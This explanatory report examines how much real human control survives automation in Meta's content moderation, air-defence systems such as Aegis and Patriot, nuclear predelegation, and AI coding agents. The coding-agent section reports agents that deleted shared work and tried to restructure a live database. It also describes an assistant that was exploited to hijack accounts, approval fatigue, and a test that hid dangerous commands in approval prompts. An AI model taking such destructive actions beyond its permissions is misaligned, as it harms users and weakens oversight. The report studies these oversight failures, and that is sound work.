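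Another failure is better documented. In March 2026, Meta launched an assistant that could reset users' passwords and change their account settings without a person's approval. Social Media Today reports that people then took over about 20,000 Instagram accounts by asking the assistant to send the accounts' verification codes to a different email address, which required no technical skill. A human support worker might also have granted such a request, but human review would probably have stopped many of the takeovers. Meta has since fixed the fault.

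### The harm that the work does to moderators

Keeping a person in the loop can also harm that person. A moderator may have to watch a video of a killing to the end to establish which rule it breaks. Moderators for Meta, YouTube and TikTok have reported seeing beheadings, child sexual abuse and people being skinned alive. *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from the Australian university RMIT, reports that 140 former moderators at one firm had been diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Some moderators at another firm became addicted to graphic material or moved towards extreme views after reading so much misinformation and hate speech.

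Companies have tried to reduce the harm to reviewers without replacing them. Meta lets reviewers blur images or remove their colour, though a recent Australian study raised doubts about how well this works. In a 2020 US legal settlement, Meta also agreed to provide counselling. Much of the work still goes to contractors in poorer countries, whose staff have complained of punishing performance targets and inadequate support. Such targets also make it doubtful how much real control reviewers have over each decision.

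Sparing people from watching graphic content is a good reason to automate some of the work, and the strongest objection to treating a human in the loop as desirable in itself. Few people would want someone to watch thousands of violent videos just so that a person made every decision. Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the jobs that suit its AI best.

The benefit for the moderators is less clear, because many of them will lose their income. In Dublin alone, RMIT counts more than a thousand jobs at risk from Meta's cuts, 720 of them at a contractor that moderates content and trains AI. In July 2026, TikTok announced plans to cut another 300 jobs there, mostly in safety work. The software learned to recognise violent and abusive posts from the decisions of moderators like these. Those who stay will handle the cases that are difficult for the software, which may be just as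 disturbing.

### The right to a human in an appeal

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires human involvement in appeals. Users can complain to a platform about a moderation decision, and the platform must reverse the decision if it was wrong. Article 20(6), as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions on these complaints and bars platforms from making them "solely on the basis of automated means".

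Article 20(6) doesn't stop software from removing a post. It helps only people who complain, about three in every hundred if users behave as YouTube's did in 2020. A platform could also comply by having software recommend an answer and a person confirm it. Like the oversight rules in the EU's AI Act, the article sets no standard for how many mistakes the staff must catch, and it sets no minimum time for reviewing a case.

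Users whose complaints a platform rejects can take the dispute to an independent body. These bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of resolved disputes, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, which counts more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms. The people who go this far probably have unusually strong cases, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary decisions, but it does suggest that the platforms' own complaint systems miss many mistakes.

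Independent reviewers can't help much if they don't see the post. Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes over moderation decisions, says that in the vast majority of account-suspension cases, platforms can't or won't provide the content it needs to review the decision. On restricted goods and services, it disagreed with about two-thirds of the removals that users challenged between April 2025 and March 2026.

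### How much of the work is fully automatic

The DSA also requires platforms to give users a reason for each restriction, to send a copy to a public database, and to state whether they used automation. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 43% of decisions as fully automated. That figure covered 3.8 billion decisions by 367 platforms over 180 days.

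That percentage is weak evidence about social media. Maynard's analysis of the data found that most of the entries come from Google Shopping, which removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month. A change at that one site could therefore move the overall share by many percentage points, even if nothing changed at Facebook or TikTok.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) covers only the eight largest social media platforms in the EU. It compares 630 million database entries from the second half of 2025 with the summary reports that these platforms must publish. TikTok classed 91% of its decisions as fully automated. X classed almost all of its decisions as manual but reported making them on the day the posts appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram classed no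 decisions as fully automated in the database, but their summary reports described extensive automated moderation.

The database indicates that a person took part in every decision at Meta. Meta may be using a different definition, one that counts a decision as partly human if a person was involved at any stage. But with entries like these, Europe's main public record can't show how far Meta has removed people from its decisions.

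In the summary reports, Facebook gave its automated systems a precision of 96%, meaning that 96 of every 100 posts they flagged as violations were violations. It gave them a recall of 52%, meaning that they found only about half of all violations. It also reported an overall accuracy of 100%, after rounding. These figures are consistent because almost all posts are harmless, so a system can miss half of the violations and still classify nearly every post correctly.

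Facebook reported that in those six months it took about 172 million actions on its own initiative under its terms. At a precision of 96%, nearly 7 million of them would be mistakes. The real number could be quite different, because people were involved in some of these actions. At this volume, a platform could need a large staff for appeals even if its software were very good.

### Whether Meta's leaders lost control

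Meta's leaders still decide what its rules forbid. In early 2025 they ended the company's fact-checking programme and relaxed its policies on hate speech. They also choose which model applies the rules, the confidence score at which it removes a post, and how many people check its decisions.

Meta's leaders have probably gained control in one respect. Under the old system, a change to the rules had to reach thousands of contracted reviewers in many countries, who might each understand it differently. Meta can now change the instructions for a model, and says that AI helps it apply human judgment "more consistently across billions of pieces of content". Its leaders gained this control by removing the people who used to apply their rules. Those reviewers lost their influence, as did users who could once get a person to reconsider a difficult case.

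But leaders also need to know what the system is doing, and several of their sources have shrunk. Risk assessors used to raise objections before a launch. Moderators who spoke a region's language could notice when a rule was catching the wrong posts. An informant told the Financial Times that Meta had too few measures of how well the new models perform, which Meta denies. If the informant is right, Meta's leaders have more power over the average decision but are less likely to hear about the bad ones.

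This problem could grow, because the models learned from human reviewers' past decisions, including those on appeals. YouTube said in 2020 that it needed human review both to train its software and to check it. If people at Meta review only a tenth of the cases they used to, those cases will have to supply most of the new training examples, and they will probably be posts that are difficult for the software to classify. Unless Meta also has people check a random sample, as the insurer could, it will learn of the software's high-confidence mistakes only when users appeal.

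## Air defence: when seconds decide

Unlike Meta, which can restore a post that its software wrongly removed, an air-defence crew cannot undo a missile strike on an airliner. The crew may also have less than half a minute to act, so since the 1980s navies and armies have had defences that can fire without waiting for a person. Few organisations value control more than the armed forces, so air defence is a good test of how far the wish to keep control holds when waiting could get people killed.

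### How Aegis and Patriot work

Aegis is the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, and Patriot is the US Army's main land-based system against aircraft and missiles. Both go through the same steps:

1. **Detect.** A radar picks up an object, and a computer turns the echoes into a track, which gives the object's position, height, speed and direction.
2. **Classify.** The computer compares the track with the known behaviour of aircraft and missiles. It also sends a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be hostile, or it may be a friendly one with broken equipment.
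3. **Prioritise.** The computer ranks the threats and matches each with a weapon.
4. **Engage.** The system launches a missile and guides it to the target.

The modes differ mainly in who starts the fourth step. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the Aegis modes in his book *Army of None* (2018). In the more manual modes, a person must approve each launch and is therefore in the loop. In the most automatic mode, the ship fires at anything that fits rules the captain has approved, unless someone stops it. The crew is then on the loop. The rules might cover any object that approaches from a certain direction above a certain speed. A separate key-operated switch can prevent the ship from firing in any mode.

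Patriot offers a similar choice of modes. In semi-automatic mode, the crew authorises each launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches at tracks it has classified as threats unless the crew intervenes. The automatic mode exists largely for ballistic missiles, because they arrive so fast.

Commanders also set a general level of permission to fire, according to *Machines Under Command*, an opinion essay in The American Mind. Under "weapons hold", a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at anything it has not positively identified as friendly. A captain can therefore move the crew from in the loop to on the loop within moments, so whether Aegis has a human in the loop depends on the mode.

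### How much time a crew has

The curve of the Earth hides low-flying missiles from a ship's radar. A radar 15 metres above the sea first detects a missile flying 5 metres above the waves when it is about 25 kilometres away. The missile arrives in about 83 seconds if it flies at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and in about 28 seconds if it flies at 900 metres a second.

The crew can't spend all of that time thinking, because the ship's own missile needs time to reach its target. If the captain wants to hit the incoming missile while it is still 10 kilometres away, which leaves some chance of a second shot, and the ship's missiles average 1,000 metres a second, the crew must fire 10 seconds before the incoming missile reaches that distance.

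| | Attack at 300 m/s | Attack at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| First sighting to impact | 83 seconds | 28 seconds |
| First sighting until the missile is 10 km away | 50 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Flight time of the ship's own missile | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Time left to track, classify and decide | 40 seconds | 7 seconds |

In forty seconds, an operator can look at a track and ask a colleague about it, but seven seconds is barely enough to read it. The computer also needs some of that time to establish the track.

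If ten missiles arrive together and one operator must approve each launch, the operator has 4 seconds per missile if they are slow and about 0.7 seconds if they are fast. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot writes that even a fully attentive person takes about half a second to see a problem and react. An operator facing ten fast missiles could therefore do little except press the approval button. If the radar also shows 20 friendly or civilian aircraft, the operator must avoid hitting those too.

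Slow weapons can cause the same difficulty if there are enough of them. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 missiles against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, an average of 178 a day. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes more than eight minutes to cover 25 kilometres. That gives an operator plenty of time to decide about one drone, but not about dozens arriving at once.

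Armed forces can gain more time to decide by detecting missiles earlier. A radar on an aircraft can detect targets over the horizon, and a missile first detected at 100 kilometres and flying at 300 metres a second takes five and a half minutes to arrive. The time available for human judgment therefore depends partly on how much a government spends on sensors, but an attacker can shorten it by buying faster missiles, or more of them.

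### The Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack.

People made this decision. According to the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. His crew sent several radio warnings and received no reply. Rogers then authorised the launch of two missiles.

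The ship's recordings showed that Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly. The plane was climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members told Rogers that it was descending towards the ship and speeding up. One of them had also picked up a military code, probably because his equipment was still pointing at Bandar Abbas airport, which military aircraft also used. Fogarty's team concluded that the crew, under stress, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

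The design of the displays made this mistake easier. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched did not show an aircraft's altitude. To learn whether the airliner was climbing, someone had to read its altitude on a small screen and compare it with an earlier reading. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US military officer, recommended that the Navy improve the displays.

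The captain of a nearby US frigate, the Sides, who was not in a gun battle, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. His decision suggests that someone under less pressure could have used the available information well. Rogers, then, had formal control and perhaps enough time, but he lacked an accurate picture of what his own computers had recorded.

The case shows that a human in the loop can make a wrong decision from correct data, but it doesn't prove that the automatic mode would have left the airliner alone. If the captain had set it to fire at any aircraft that came close and ignored warnings, the same 290 people might have been killed sooner.

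People have made similar mistakes with less automation. In 1994 two US F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people. One government investigation, cited in the Technology and Society essay, found 130 human errors behind the accident.

### The Patriot deaths of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews made the opposite mistake and trusted a computer that was wrong. In the early hours of 23 March, a US battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members.

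The British Ministry of Defence reported in a 2004 summary of its investigation that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world rather than only those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification equipment was not working, probably because of a power failure that gave the aircraft's crew no warning. The Patriot battery's main communications equipment was still in transit, so its crew had little information from other units.

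The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They believed a missile was coming for them, and they fired. The investigators thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the plane's flight path was changing. But the Army had trained the crew to react quickly and to trust the system.

The next day, a US F-16 pilot fired at a radar after his instruments warned that it had locked on to his aircraft. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

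On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The computers had shown a ballistic missile that did not exist. In Scharre's account, an officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The crew had formal control, but by readying the launchers they had effectively given permission to fire without meaning to.

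In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that Patriot had done well against missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success in nine engagements. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the war, and about 60 Patriot units were in the area. The board estimated that this gave the batteries millions of opportunities to see a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could kill someone.

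Suppose there were two million such opportunities and the computers mistook a friendly aircraft for a threat once in 200,000. They would raise ten false alarms, compared with nine real threats. A crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong more than half the time, although the system classified 99.9995% of friendly aircraft correctly. Accuracy alone is not enough to judge such a system, because the number of friendly aircraft matters just as much.

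The board identified three main weaknesses. The equipment for recognising friendly aircraft performed poorly. The batteries also lacked good information about what was happening around them. Finally, the system was largely automatic and the Army taught operators to trust it, because the designers had planned for heavy missile attacks. In the war, Patriot crews actually faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

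### Why the operators trusted the system

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence school, asked a similar question after the shootings. He worried that crews had not been watching their screens and had trusted the automation completely. He turned to John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since its early years.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley argued that the Army had automated Patriot without working out what its operators should do. Their job had changed from controlling engagements to supervising a computer, a task that he, like Bainbridge, thought people did badly. Tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army had neither fully fixed the problem nor taught crews to expect it.

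Crews trained largely by practising the correct sequence of actions. This prepared them to work quickly when the computer was right, but to notice that it was wrong, they needed to understand how it classified a track and what else could produce the same pattern. Hawley thought this expertise took years to develop, but the Army regularly moved people to other jobs. Automation had also allowed the Army to use less experienced crews, even though supervising the automation required more experience than before.

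After 2003 the Army revised Patriot's software and gave operators more advanced training, including on when to question the computer. These changes returned some real control to the crews, but the Army kept the automatic mode because crews still needed it against ballistic missiles. Hawley doubted that better training would solve the problem unless the Army also changed how it selected people and how long it kept them in the job.

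In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) studied 28 air defence systems from several countries and found the same trend well beyond Patriot. They argued that decades of automation had turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors. In their view, operators have meaningful control only if they understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the surrounding situation, and can question the system's choice. They found that operators often met none of these conditions in combat.

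They also argued that nobody had openly debated this change. Each improvement responded to a faster missile or a larger attack, and armed forces came to treat the reduced human role as normal. If they are right, commanders lost control despite wanting to keep it, because they never faced a single decision about whether to give it up.

The case studies were all disasters, though, and successful interceptions rarely attract a public inquiry, so these cases can show how control fails but not how often. Commanders may also have understood that they were giving up some control for speed and accepted it, since a ship's crew who insist on approving every launch may respond too slowly to survive.

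One of the disasters that Bode and Watts discuss had little to do with automation. In January 2020, an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian investigators said that the crew had failed to realign the launcher's radar after moving it, so its readings were off by more than 100 degrees. The operator's commanders had kept formal control of the launch, but when he couldn't reach them because the communications link had failed, he fired without their approval.

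The same problems have persisted on Aegis ships. In December 2024, 36 years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after the ship's crew mistook the jet for an incoming missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, found that the crew had a poor picture of the situation and that the decision to fire was wrong given the information available.

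### What Eisenhower gave up

Short warning times have also put pressure on the decision to use nuclear weapons. President Dwight Eisenhower believed that this decision belonged to the president, but in 1956 he approved arrangements for US commanders to use nuclear weapons in air defence without asking him first. Broader instructions followed in 1957. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, has published declassified documents on these decisions.

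The weapons included Genie, a nuclear-armed rocket that fighters could fire at formations of Soviet bombers. A bomber flying at 250 metres a second covers 150 kilometres in ten minutes. In that time, officers would have had to find the president, explain the situation and get the order back to a pilot. Eisenhower therefore allowed commanders to act on their own if an attack left no time to reach him.

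Eisenhower cared about control, and he attached conditions and worried about misuse. He gave up some control over when the weapons would be used because he feared that they would otherwise be useless in the attack they were meant to stop. In January 1961 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned President John F. Kennedy that under these arrangements a commander who faced a large Soviet attack and couldn't reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

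At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement has no legal force and no means of verification. The United States had already made a more specific promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use.

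Eisenhower's arrangements would have fit the Lima statement, because a human, an officer with advance permission, would still have made the decision. The statement rules out a machine that launches by itself, but it doesn't specify which person must decide, how much time that person needs, or how far a computer may shape the warning they see.

This promise was also less risky for the two presidents than it would have been for Eisenhower, because both countries now have nuclear missiles on submarines, which are likely to survive a first attack. A president who can retaliate later has less reason to let a subordinate or a machine fire immediately. The captain of a ship under attack usually has no such reserve. Governments that want to keep a person in charge can therefore build forces that make waiting less dangerous, as well as write rules.

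### What US policy requires

A writer in Providence, a magazine on religion and foreign policy, points out that Pentagon policy has never required a human in the loop, except for nuclear weapons. Officials often tell worried audiences that the policy will always keep a human in the loop, and he has heard this at conferences more times than he can count.

Pentagon policy, set out in Directive 3000.09 (issued in 2012 and revised in 2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), this means that people are involved more broadly in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that a person must control it by hand. In a separate note, the Congressional Research Service (2026) says explicitly that the requirement does not mean a human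 must be in the loop.

The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate. The US government defended the vagueness in 2018, arguing that the right level differs between weapons and situations. The time calculation above partly supports this argument, since a rule that suited a 40-second decision would be useless for a 7-second one. But if a commander can call any level of judgment appropriate, the rule won't keep a person in the loop when removing one would be faster or more convenient.

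The directive relies more on review in advance. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces use it. Testing must show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy trying to fool it, and that it stays within limits of time and place. If it can't stay within them, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. A weapon changed by machine learning must be tested again. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", and a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

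Systems like Aegis and Patriot mostly don't need the senior review, because the directive exempts weapons that defend crewed ships and occupied bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as operators supervise them. The Pentagon has therefore accepted humans on the loop as normal where there is the least time to decide.

In other weapons, the technology may no longer require a person in the loop. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes weapons that could already run fully autonomously and remain semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Commanders could remove the person from such a weapon by changing an instruction, without any new engineering.

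### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) cites the rapid progress of AI as the reason. It calls for faster adoption of AI and criticises earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy".

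The memorandum also calls for controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action as needed. A human on the loop could satisfy that definition, and so could a commander who reads about a mistake afterwards and changes the settings. The memorandum is much firmer about suppliers. No company may be able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to disable, degrade or significantly change an AI system that the armed forces depend on.

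This concern followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the company had refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive action against it. The Pentagon's leaders clearly wanted control, but they wanted it over a supplier that was insisting on limits to autonomy. As with the shop's manager and clerk, a wish for control at the top may do nothing to keep a person in each decision.

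Senator Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later about the danger of a rushed revision (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also feared that an enemy might trick hastily introduced weapons into causing such an incident so that the host country would expel US forces. The Patriot deaths make his first fear reasonable, since testers had seen the misclassifications before the war.

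The Pentagon has put much more effort into using autonomous weapons than into overseeing them. Its office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*), while CSIS reports a budget request of roughly $54 billion for the group responsible for autonomous warfare. The Pentagon also plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its mission includes quickly building large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons, which will be hard to supervise one by one.

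### What commanders say they want

Some senior officers want more human control than the directive requires. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, told a conference in May 2026 that there would "always be a human in the loop" when his forces use violence. His reason was that machines can't be held accountable, as Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026) reports. White, writing for the military news site Task & Purpose, reports that Bradley also insisted his command does not let computers order or carry out lethal actions.

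Bradley was less absolute about the future. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that he could imagine AI deciding which targets to hit, provided people were confident it would use violence only where they intended. A person who approves a list of targets that AI has chosen is still in the loop but may have little real control over what is on it.

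In *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano (2026) object to relying on a final approval mainly because algorithms may already have made many of the decisions that led to a strike by the time an AI system prompts a person to approve it. The Vincennes illustrates the problem even without AI. Rogers based his decision on what others had told him, so his final approval could not correct errors he didn't know about.

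Special forces also usually have more time than a ship under missile attack, and they often choose when to strike. Bradley's statement is good evidence that he wants to keep people in charge, but it doesn't show whether he would still do so with seven seconds to decide.

Major John Heins of the US Air Force addressed that situation in *Letting Go of the Loop* (2018), a paper for the Naval War College. He argued that US commanders must give up some control to autonomous weapons because an enemy who automates killing could act before Americans could react. The United States would then have to automate too or risk losing. The firms in the two-firm game face the same choice, except that they risk lost profit instead of defeat. Heins recommended starting with defensive weapons, which he thought the public would accept more easily and which would help develop the technology for offensive ones.

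That recommendation is a reason to treat air defence as more than a special case. If Heins is right, the automatic modes that people accept for shooting down missiles could get armed forces used to automatic attack. But the strongest argument for automatic defence is that a ship with a missile on its way can't wait, and this doesn't apply to most attacks because attackers often can.

### Targets on the ground

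AI already helps to choose targets on the ground, where people usually approve the strike. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, a Palantir system, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the 2026 war on Iran. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but each review may have taken longer. Fifty teams working in parallel could have spent 72 minutes on each target, and planners may have checked some targets months earlier. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so nobody outside it can yet say whether reviewers lacked time, information or the willingness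 to object. AI has reduced the number of people involved in some targeting. AP cites a case study in which a US Army corps used 2,000 fewer people to direct artillery as efficiently as the best earlier unit.

Rules written for weapons may also not cover software that recommends targets. CSIS argues that the directive should cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human input, as well as the drones or missiles it commands. In June 2026 members of Congress were seeking controls on a wider group of systems, including those that only help plan operations or recommend an attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

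### The case for weapons without live oversight

Some philosophers and officers think people can control a weapon without being able to step in. Wood (2026) argues that a commander can have meaningful control over a weapon by limiting beforehand what it may attack, where and for how long, even if nobody can guide or stop it after launch.

Wood compares this to a thermostat. Someone who sets an office to 72 degrees controls the temperature, even though the thermostat makes every later adjustment. If a visiting colleague with a medical condition finds the room too cold, the person who set the thermostat forgot something but still had control. Wood defends only systems that extend a person's will in this way, not those to which a person hands over the judgment itself. He also assumes that the people who build and use such weapons are trying to obey the law.

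On this view, a captain who sets Aegis to fire at fast objects from one direction for the next ten minutes has made a real decision, and perhaps a better one than an operator could make in 0.7 seconds. Limits on trading algorithms work in much the same way.

Filler similarly argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that as people become less able to react in time, responsibility moves to those who design the system, write the rules and authorise its use. He compares this to the captain of a ship, who answers for a collision even if she was asleep when it happened. But someone can be responsible for an outcome without controlling it. The sleeping captain has real control only to the extent that she trained her crew well and gave them good orders.

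The Tornado shootdown is the hardest case for control in advance. People had set the limits beforehand, but their criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad. Wood could reply that this was a failure to set good limits, like forgetting the colleague. But the Patriot crew had not written the criteria and did not know how easily a friendly aircraft could meet them, so the limits did not express the crew's judgment. The people who wrote them were preparing for a different war. Control in advance therefore needs someone who understands both the system and the place where it will operate, and who can change the limits when they no longer fit the situation. Without live oversight, there is no last chance to notice that mismatch, although the crew in 2003 had about a minute to notice it and did not.

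## AI coding agents: what users do with approval prompts

Programmers who use AI coding agents approve almost everything the agents ask to do, and many turn off the approval prompts. Unlike an air-defence crew, they usually have time to think, and generally no law or union contract requires them to stay in the loop, so their behaviour is a fairly direct test of how much people value control when keeping it takes a few seconds and a click. The companies that make the agents can also log what users do.

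### Why a coding agent asks before it acts

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on a computer. If someone asks it to fix a fault in a shop's refund page, it searches the shop's files, edits the code, runs commands to test the change and tries again if the test fails. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent, Claude Code. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

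Some of these actions can do damage, such as deleting a database or sending a password to another computer. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that such effects may leave no trace in the finished code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that one agent inside the company misread an instruction and deleted work from a shared code store, and that another tried to restructure a live database.

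Claude Code used to show an approval prompt before it changed a file or ran a command. The user could allow that one action, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask about similar actions again. The user could also start a session in a mode that skipped nearly all the prompts. In that mode, the user was on the loop while watching the agent and out of the loop after leaving the desk.

### Letting go, or stepping back to watch

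Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds.

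People may want control at first and give it up as they get used to the agent. Anthropic favors the interpretation that they stop approving each step so they can watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. The increase in interruptions supports this, since people who had simply stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more. Many developers also describe themselves this way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69.2% of survey respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary.

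But people mostly interrupt to steer the work. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason was to add technical context or a correction (32%), and the next was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Of the 203 developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, while 34% had done so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Steering gives people control over what the agent produces, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop a harmful command, which may finish before anyone has read it.

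Watching also works only if the problem is visible. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a controlled study, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faults with no outward sign. Participants who missed these faults were often highly confident, and some saw evidence of a fault but misread it.

The February figures don't show which reading is right. They are averages over all users with a given amount of experience, so they don't show whether the people who stopped approving were the ones who interrupted. Everyone in the data had joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was using the agent several times a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to automate from the start. Anthropic says that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. It also notes that the product asked for approval unless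 users changed the setting, so some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people who never wanted the prompts and took a while to turn them off.

Two other figures from the same study fit the first reading better. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may reasonably have stepped in less because the agent needed less help. In software that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where the work was harder to check.

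### What people approve and what they reject

By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In March the company had reported 93%. It blames approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop paying attention to what they approve. The Citigroup trader who clicked past 711 warnings may also have stopped paying attention to them.

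The approval rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, since nearly all the commands may be harmless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, which makes fatigue more plausible because it shows they were willing to say no.

A plan sets out what the agent intends to do before it starts. The person who asked for a better refund page probably has an opinion about whether to rewrite the whole page, but may have none about a long command full of abbreviations. Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions found the same division, with people making on average about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A deleted database is usually a problem with how the task was done. Rejecting a plan may also only mean asking for a better one, so the rejection rates for plans and commands aren't fully comparable.

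Many users had chosen to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either skipped the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

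Developers' own accounts are only a little more reassuring. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee found reading each request exhausting, and another said the prompts defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

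Among the developers who told Wu and colleagues that they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make people more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Careless people may run into more problems, so this doesn't show that knowledge makes people careless. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own habits. Wu and colleagues also discarded almost two-thirds of their 583 submissions, many because people had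 answered too fast.

### A dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic tested whether people would notice a command they should refuse. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, telling them only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one ordinary approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

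The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. An automated check, in which software rather than a person reviews the action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The table shows the four possible results, calculated from the totals that Anthropic published.

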